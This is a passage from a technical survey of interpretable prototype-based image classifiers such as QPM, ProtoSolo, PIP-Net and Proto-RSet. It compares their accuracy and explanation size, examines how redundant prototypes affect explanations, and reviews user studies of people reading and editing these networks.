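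Five features per class are too few if the features stay fixed. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the birds with five features per class. Accuracy was 78.0%, against 86.6% for the dense layer, and the species still used 809 different features in all.

QPM instead selects 50 of the 2,048 features and assigns exactly five to each species, all with a weight of 1. An optimisation program searches for features that correlate with their assigned species, differ from one another and respond in small regions. The feature extractor then trains further while the assignment stays fixed. QPM reached 85.1% on birds, 91.8% on cars and 74.2% on ImageNet, where it was 1.9 points below the dense network.

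Most of the improvement over the fixed features seems to come from this further training. The SLDD-Model, which selects 50 features with Wong and colleagues' solver and then retrains the network, reached 84.5% on birds, close to QPM's 85.1%.

QPM also penalises selecting similar features. When the bonus for small regions was not used, this penalty lowered the average similarity between a feature and its closest counterpart from 33.9% to 22.7% and raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.0%. During selection, two features count as similar if they correlate with the same classes. A head feature and a wing feature for the same species can therefore be treated as redundant even though they show different parts.

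Since all weights are 1, shared features cancel when we compare two classes, and only the others matter. In an example from Norrenbrock and colleagues, the Rottweiler and the Doberman differ only in the feature for the head. As this explanation predicts, the network classifies a Doberman as a Rottweiler when its head is not visible.

### Deciding by a path of tests

ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a binary tree instead of using a weighted sum. Each test checks whether one prototype is present, and the answer determines the next test until the path reaches a prediction. According to the comparison by Nauta and colleagues, ProtoTree classified 82.2% of the bird photographs correctly with 202 prototypes in total and an average of 8.3 per decision. That average is close to the minimum for 200 species, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 128 outcomes and eight can distinguish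 256.

A tree does not add up contributions from its prototypes, so duplicate prototypes cannot split a contribution between them. A duplicate on the same path would only repeat a question. But a path can contain several "no" answers, so the explanation may rely on the reasoning by elimination that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid. A wrong answer near the start can also lead to a branch that does not contain the correct species.

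### Deciding by one prototype per class

*ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) has ten prototypes per class but uses only the highest-scoring one. In its example of a Laysan albatross, the best prototype for that class has a similarity score of 4.99 and adds 15.89 points, while the best western gull prototype scores 1.92 and adds 5.11. The weights are therefore about 3.2 and 2.7. The weights connecting prototypes to other classes are all smaller than 0.005, so one term accounts for almost all of each logit.

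Taking the maximum keeps copies of a prototype from splitting credit, because two copies that each score 4 count as a single 4. But the explanation of the whole network still includes 2,000 bird prototypes, and comparing two species requires one prototype from each.

Experiments with variants show how the design affects accuracy:

| Version | Birds (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, one prototype per class | 72.6 | 87.7 |
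| ProtoPNet, best of ten per class | 72.4 | 87.4 |
| ProtoPNet, sum of ten per class, without projection | 79.8 | 89.9 |
| ProtoSolo, with projection | 74.8 | 89.1 |
| ProtoSolo, without projection | 74.9 | 89.5 |

Choosing the best of ten prototypes was no more accurate than having only one. On birds, ProtoSolo was 4.9 points less accurate than a ProtoPNet that added up ten contributions and also skipped projection. On cars, ProtoPNet without projection was slightly more accurate than ProtoSolo. Peng and colleagues report that ProtoSolo outperformed every other network on cars, but their comparison uses ProtoPNet's accuracy with projection, which was 86.1%.

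Skipping projection also removes the step that creates exact copies. In ProtoPNet, however, it makes the displayed image less reliable, because a bird prototype was typically at a distance of 1.36 from its nearest training patch. The similarity formula gives such a patch a score of only about 0.4. In ProtoSolo, the distance was 0.01.

### What a whole feature map can show

ProtoSolo's prototypes do not represent parts in the way ProtoPNet's do. ProtoPNet compares a prototype with the values of all channels in one cell, while ProtoSolo compares it with the values of one channel in all 49 cells and keeps the best match among 64 channels. Peng and colleagues made this change to give the single prototype more information, and it raised accuracy by 2.4 points on birds and 1.7 on cars.

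A ProtoSolo prototype therefore records where a channel responds but not which channel it is. On a simplified 2 × 2 grid, for example, a prototype might have a 1 in the upper left and 0 elsewhere. Any channel that responds only in the upper left would match it perfectly, whether that channel detects wings or beaks.

Position also matters more than in ProtoPNet. If the response moves to the upper right cell, the squared distance becomes 2 and the similarity falls from its maximum of 9.2 to 0.4, whereas ProtoPNet would detect the wing in either cell.

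The software marks the region where the matched channel responds most strongly, which may well be a head or a wing. But the similarity score depends on all 49 cells, including those with weak responses. The claim that one part of the photograph looks like one part of a training photograph therefore no longer describes the comparison accurately.

### Accuracy and explanation size compared

The following table counts the prototypes, or features, that support the predicted class. For ProtoTree, it counts the tests on the path.

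| Method and feature extractor | Birds: accuracy (%) | Birds: per decision | Birds: in all | Cars: accuracy (%) | Cars: per decision | Cars: in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3 | 4 | 495 | 88.2 | 4 | 515 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 5 | 731 | 86.5 | 4 | 669 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet | 82.2 | 8.3 | 202 | 86.6 | 8.5 | 195 |
| ProtoS-ViT, DINOv2 | 85.2 | 6 | 39 | 93.5 | 7 | 54 |
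| Elastic net with fixed features, ResNet-50 | 78.0 | 5 | 809 | 86.8 | 5 | 807 |
| QPM, ResNet-50 | 85.1 | 5 | 50 | 91.8 | 5 | 50 |
| ProtoSolo, ResNet-50 | 74.9 | 1 | 2,000 | 89.5 | 1 | 1,960 |

Cutting the number of prototypes per species from ten to about five need not reduce accuracy, but cutting it to one reduced accuracy on birds. Differences of a few points between methods mean little because the feature extractors and training settings vary. For example, ProtoS-ViT's accuracy on birds was 79.1% when it used OpenCLIP, another pretrained vision transformer, instead of DINOv2.

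### Good evidence missing from a short list

Wong and colleagues tested how much information lies outside the ten features with the largest weights for each class. They classified images using either those ten features or only the remaining ones. Places-10 is a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene.

| Dataset and final layer | All features (%) | Ten largest weights (%) | Remaining features (%) |
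|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Places-10, dense | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| Places-10, sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |

In the sparse Places-10 layer, the top ten features alone achieve the full accuracy, and the rest do no better than guessing. The dense layer, however, reaches 81.2% accuracy without its ten most heavily weighted features, so its remaining features contain nearly as much evidence as the complete set. The sparse layer's result therefore doesn't show that the network's other features are useless.

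The earlier near-copies with scores of 4.00 and 4.05 showed that an L1 penalty can select among correlated prototypes almost arbitrarily. If the two must add 8 points in total, the weights with the smallest elastic-net penalty depend on α:

| Penalty | Weight at score 4.00 | Weight at score 4.05 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 only, α = 1 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Elastic net, α = 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.61 |
| Elastic net, α = 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

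If another sample of photographs reversed the two scores, L1 alone would keep the other prototype. An elastic net can keep both, and Wong and colleagues note that highly correlated features enter the layer together as the penalty weakens. The list is then longer because it includes both copies. How evenly the weight is divided between them depends on α. With α = 0.99, the value used in timing tests of the solver, one copy still has more than four times the weight of the other.

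Dropping one of two near-identical wing prototypes does little harm, since the reader still sees a wing. Dropping a prototype matters more when correlated prototypes show different parts, such as the head and wing of one species, because an L1 fit may keep only the head. The remaining prototypes correctly show which features the network uses, but the wing's absence doesn't mean it was a poor clue. The network may also fail when the head is hidden, even if its feature extractor still recognises the wing.

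### Few prototypes that each mean several things

A short list of prototypes is less useful if each prototype stands for several features. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with clip-art pictures, where each picture in one class contains either a sun or a dog. A network with few prototypes might learn a single prototype that responds to both. The final layer would be sparse, but a reader who saw the sun as the prototype would misunderstand its response to a dog.

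Purity, which measures how consistently a prototype matches one body part, provides some evidence of such mixing. On the bird images, purity was 0.14 for ProtoTree and 0.46 for ProtoPNet, which has ten times as many prototypes. PIP-Net reached 0.65 with a ResNet-50 and 0.93 with a ConvNeXt-Tiny, so a smaller set of prototypes is not necessarily less pure.

A prototype with high purity responds at the same body part across images, but its evidence may come from elsewhere. Turbé and colleagues used FunnyBirds to test whether explanations highlight the parts that distinguish two species. ProtoS-ViT scored 99% and PIP-Net 1%. PIP-Net had 47 prototypes for 50 species and used an average of one per decision, which often responded at a patch outside all the bird's parts. The researchers conclude that the patch encoded information from elsewhere in the image.

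PIP-Net's prototypes may also detect whole species. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how much of each prototype's total response came from a single class. The average on the birds was 24% for PIP-Net and 3% for QPM, and some PIP-Net prototypes had 99% of their response in one class. Such a prototype may combine every feature that distinguishes the species, in which case the explanation is only that the bird looks like its species.

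Sharing features across species makes each feature less likely to detect only one species, but does not ensure that it has a single meaning. Each of QPM's 50 features is used for 20 bird species on average, and one feature could respond to the beak of some species and the tail of others. Norrenbrock and colleagues consider such mixed features likely and hard to measure, so they did not test whether each feature represents something a person would recognise.

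## Studies of people reading and editing the explanations

No experiment on prototype networks seems to have directly tested how the size or redundancy of an explanation affects the people reading it. Such an experiment would use the same decision by the same network and vary only the number of prototypes people see, or only how many of those prototypes show the same feature. Researchers have instead compared explanations from different networks or let people edit a network, and we learn less from those studies about what makes an explanation hard to read.

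### Choosing between species without their names

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in all, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The studies compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with GradCAM and BagNet, which explain predictions with heatmaps instead of prototypes.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet's explanations, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. In the other task, they saw explanations for four species and tried to pick the correct one. For photographs that the networks had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with GradCAM. Guessing would give 25%. Kim and colleagues hid the species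 names so that participants could not rely on their knowledge of birds.

The researchers varied neither the number of prototypes nor their overlap, but their preparations suggest that the size of an explanation matters. ProtoTree's 511 decision nodes and up to ten steps per decision overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants in the main study decided only the last two steps. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues left out most technical details and showed the matched pairs of prototype and image region. The 54.5% result therefore applies to a simplified explanation, and participants never had to weigh a full list of contributions.

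The ProtoPNet studies took an average of 13.6 minutes, about twice as long as the GradCAM studies, which averaged 6.9 minutes. ProtoPNet participants probably took longer partly because they also rated how similar each prototype was to the matched region. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's similarity scores, so people who look for duplicate prototypes by eye may group them differently from the network.

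### Guessing the network's decision from ten prototypes

Davoodi and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk, but they report the number of answers rather than the number of participants. Workers had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers excluded those who failed hidden check questions. The networks classified birds, cars, and seven groups of cats and dogs.

The first two experiments tested individual prototypes. In the first, participants looked at 1,304 pairs of prototypes and chose those that marked a relevant part of the subject. In the second, they looked at 1,984 pairs of matches and chose those in which the prototype and the matched region showed the same concept. They could choose one, both or neither from each pair. In the third experiment, participants looked at 607 explanations, each with the ten most strongly activated prototypes, and had to say which class the network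 had predicted.

| Network | Acceptable prototypes (%) | Similar matches (%) | Decisions guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

ProtoPNet's decisions were the easiest for participants to guess, even though Deformable ProtoPNet, SPARROW and TesNet all penalise small angles between prototypes. This result is weak evidence about redundancy, because participants saw each prototype's class number. If seven of the ten prototypes belong to class 12, a participant can answer "12" without looking at the pictures, whether the seven are copies of one head prototype or show seven different parts of the bird. In ProtoPool, where several classes share a prototype, participants saw three class numbers per prototype and could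 not simply count.

Only the networks were tested with different numbers of prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues kept between 1 and 100 of the most activated bird prototypes and checked how often the decision stayed the same. With ten prototypes, most of ProtoPNet's decisions stayed the same, but only 12% of ProtoPool's did. With 100 of ProtoPool's 202 prototypes, the figure was 39%. The researchers then showed participants only photographs for which ten prototypes reproduced the decision, so the high scores in the table exclude decisions that required more than ten.

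Using very few prototypes can also make an explanation less convincing. On the cat and dog images, TesNet was about 88% accurate with only one prototype per class, but the prototypes looked very different from the regions they matched. A prototype only has to be closer to its own class than to the others, so it can classify well without resembling the photograph. The same risk applies to ProtoSolo, which claims to lower cognitive complexity by using a single prototype per class.

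### What newer studies compare

The user studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly examine how clear individual prototypes are. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people answered 42 questions each. In half the questions, they rated how consistent a prototype's example images were, and in the other half they looked for the matching region in a new image. Ten copies of a clear prototype would all get good results on both tasks. *Tell me why* (2025) found that prototypes were on average 86% consistent with one category, but did not examine how they work together to justify a prediction.

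*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to a test of whole explanations. This 2026 study compared showing people prototypes with showing them no explanation, using two groups of 25 people who tried to predict the decisions of a simulated racing car. This design can test whether prototypes help, but not how many a person needs.

Researchers have studied length more directly in other kinds of explanations. Kim and colleagues mention that *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) used HIVE to look for the ideal complexity of concept-based explanations. Any limit found there may not apply to prototypes, because comparing two image patches is a different task from reading a concept.

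### Several pictures with one contribution

Repetition can help a reader when several pictures illustrate the same prototype. A reader can't tell from a single patch of a red throat whether the network responds to the colour, the shape or the feathers around it. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore represents each prototype as a ball in the network's space and shows several training patches from inside it. In its example of a ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single picture suggests that the red throat matters, while the additional pictures suggest a broader feature that includes the grey head and its transition to the body.

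All patches inside a ball receive the same similarity score. For a patch at squared distance d² from the centre, the score is the smaller of

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) and log((r + 1) / (r + ε))

where r sets the size of the ball. With r = 0.5 and a negligible ε, patches at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.4 both score 1.10, whereas ProtoPNet would give them 2.40 and 1.25. Outside the ball, the score falls with distance as usual. The prototype still has one score and one weight per class, so five pictures of a wing add one contribution to the list. Five separate wing prototypes would add five.

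To test the effect on readers, Ma and colleagues chose ten photographs, showed participants explanations for the two species the network considered most likely, and asked which one it had predicted. They collected 50 responses on Mechanical Turk and removed one from each of the two surveys. Participants were right 62.1% of the time with several pictures per prototype and 51.5% with ProtoPNet's single pictures. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003), and ProtoPNet's result was not significantly better than guessing.

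Of these studies, this one is the closest to a controlled test of repetition, but its two surveys used separately trained networks, so differences between the prototypes could explain some of the gain. Showing either one picture or several from the same network would isolate the effect of repetition.

The method also doesn't prevent two balls from representing the same feature. In the ProtoPNet version, a modified cluster cost pulls all ten prototypes of a species towards every training photograph of that species, and all ten can match the same patch. On average, between 1,972 and 1,993 of the 2,000 prototypes remained, depending on the feature extractor. Readers may understand each entry better but still have nearly as many to read.

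### Why deleting one duplicate may not remove a feature

People who edit a network usually want it to stop using a feature, such as a watermark that appears only on photographs of one species. If two duplicate prototypes match the watermark, deleting one may not help. As with the two wing copies, refitting the final layer can double the remaining prototype's weight, which gives the watermark as much influence as before.

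*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* calls deleting prototypes "very fragile" because, if the remaining prototypes continue to train, one of them can learn the unwanted feature again, even if it was not a duplicate of the deleted one at first. Freezing the remaining prototypes and refitting only the final layer prevents this, but a network that relied heavily on the watermark may be left with few useful prototypes.

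The method proposed instead, ProtoPDebug, penalises the feature wherever it appears. A person inspects each prototype on the training images that activate it most and marks unwanted matches. The software cuts out the matched region and adds it to a list of forbidden examples. During further training, it adds the cost

(1/v) Σ over classes of the largest similarity(p, f)

where v is the number of classes, p runs over the prototypes of a class, and f over its forbidden examples. If two copies match a forbidden watermark, moving only one away does not lower the cost, because the maximum stays the same. The cost falls only when both have moved. Another term rewards prototypes for staying close to examples that the person wants to keep.

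In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, correcting a network that classifies five bird species raised its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of prototype activation on relevant pixels from 0.68 to 0.88. The corrections took two rounds because the network sometimes replaced one unwanted feature with another, in one case tree branches with a chain. On chest X-rays, corrections raised the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54.

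These experiments show that feedback on prototypes can improve a network. A later version adds an online experiment with laypeople and reports that the feedback was simple to give and effective. But the bird network had only two prototypes per species, so its results do not show how well people would manage with ten per species.

### Finding another good final layer

Retraining after every correction is slow. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) instead calculate many good final layers in advance. A Rashomon set is the collection of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Their method, Proto-RSet, finds such a set for ProtoPNet's final layer.

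The method starts from a trained network and, like ProtoPNet's last training stage, changes only the final-layer weights. It also sets to zero the weights between each prototype and the classes other than its own, which leaves one weight per prototype.

Next, the software finds the weights w* with the lowest training loss, which here is the cross-entropy plus a small penalty on large weights. It approximates the loss near that minimum by

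loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Donnelly and colleagues accept all weights whose approximate loss is at most 10% above the minimum. These weights form an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss.

Two similar wing prototypes illustrate this. Suppose their best weights are 1 and 1, the minimum loss is 0.20, and the limit is therefore 0.22. Suppose also that the loss rises by

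2 × (change in the sum of the weights)² + 0.005 × (change in their difference)²

Raising both weights from 1 to 1.05 increases their sum by 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.02, the maximum allowed. Changing them to 2 and 0 instead keeps the sum the same but changes the difference by 2, which also raises the loss by 0.02. The user can therefore reject the second prototype and receive a network that uses only the first.

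When a user rejects a prototype, the software keeps only the part of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. This part is itself an ellipsoid, so the user can reject another prototype in the same way. If there is no such part, the software reports that the user cannot remove the prototype within the chosen limit. In the example, this would happen if changes in the difference raised the loss as much as changes in the sum. Even the best weights without the second prototype would then raise the loss by 4, far more than 0.02.

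The edited networks give direct evidence that the contributions in one trained network are not unique. Removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415, and in another case, removing a prototype for the least auklet raised a second prototype's weight from 5.014 to 9.029. Since the similarity scores are frozen, the second prototype's contribution rises by 80% on every photograph. The final layers before and after the edit have nearly the same training loss, so the loss gives little reason to treat either contribution as correct.

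This evidence extends the earlier algebra to trained networks and to prototypes that are not exact copies. Donnelly and colleagues describe prototypes 414 and 415 as fairly different. They also penalized small angles between prototypes during training, but this evidently did not make the weights unique. However, final layers that count as "nearly equally good" can still differ somewhat in their predictions, and a limit wider than 10% would admit more of them.

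### How many prototypes people can remove

Donnelly and colleagues tested prototype removal on birds, cars and dogs with six feature extractors each, for 18 combinations. They removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes one after another. Proto-RSet maintained or slightly improved test accuracy in every combination, and each removal took at most a few seconds. According to the main text, completely deleting the prototypes and refitting the other weights also preserved accuracy but took much longer.

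These results do not mean that most prototypes are dispensable. The bird networks began with 8 to 16 prototypes per species, so removing 100 affected only about 3% to 6% of the total. Removing them at random is also unlikely to leave a species with none.

A network for skin lesions was a harder test because it had only 21 distinct prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues identified ten that duplicated another prototype or did not focus on the lesion. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software displayed a warning that the tenth could not be removed. When the researchers removed all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. A prototype that looks wrong to a person can therefore be essential to the network's accuracy, at least while its other prototypes stay fixed.

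Adding alternative prototypes solved that problem but made the explanation longer. The researchers drew 25 new prototypes at random from the training patches and removed nine that showed mainly background. They could then remove all ten original targets and return to 70.4% accuracy. The resulting network had 27 prototypes, compared with 12 after the first round of editing.

### Laypeople searching through 1,509 prototypes

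To test Proto-RSet with users, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species. They judged that 27 of the resulting network's 1,509 prototypes clearly focused on the squares. They then asked people recruited through the online platform Prolific to remove every prototype that focused on the squares.

Of the 51 people who completed the task, the researchers excluded 20 who found too few of the 27 marked prototypes or removed more than two that came from photographs without a square. The other 31 took 33.6 minutes and removed 80.8 prototypes on average, about three times as many as the researchers had marked. Validation accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 when the software set the same weights to zero without adjusting the others. ProtoPDebug raised accuracy by an average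 of 0.8 points, but its results varied much more, and it took 93.7 minutes of computation, compared with 2.1 for Proto-RSet.

Donnelly and colleagues offered a bonus for finding and correcting every error within 30 minutes, and only 4 of the 51 participants earned it. This suggests that checking a whole network is difficult, although the study had no group with a shorter list for comparison. The participants were looking for bright squares, and subtle duplicates, such as two prototypes of the same wing, would presumably be harder to spot.

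Even a careful user can leave the feature in the network. The researchers examined the edits of one person who had found all 27 prototypes. Under a broader criterion, which counted any prototype whose box lay mostly on a square, seven remained after the Proto-RSet edit and 21 after the ProtoPDebug edit. With Proto-RSet, the user could have removed the remaining seven by rejecting them too. ProtoPDebug, however, only penalises a forbidden feature and does not guarantee its removal.

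*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) shows a simpler edit, in which people can correct a network by directly disabling unwanted prototypes. If the final layer is not refitted, a duplicate of a disabled prototype keeps its old weight and does not take over the disabled prototype's weight, but people still have to find the duplicate.

Some edits deliberately add prototypes. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), participants first decided whether a prototype was inconsistent, then sorted its patches into two concepts. The software split the prototype accordingly, and participants judged whether each new prototype was more consistent than the original. A successful split replaces one ambiguous prototype with two clearer ones, so the number of prototypes alone does not measure how easy an explanation is to understand.
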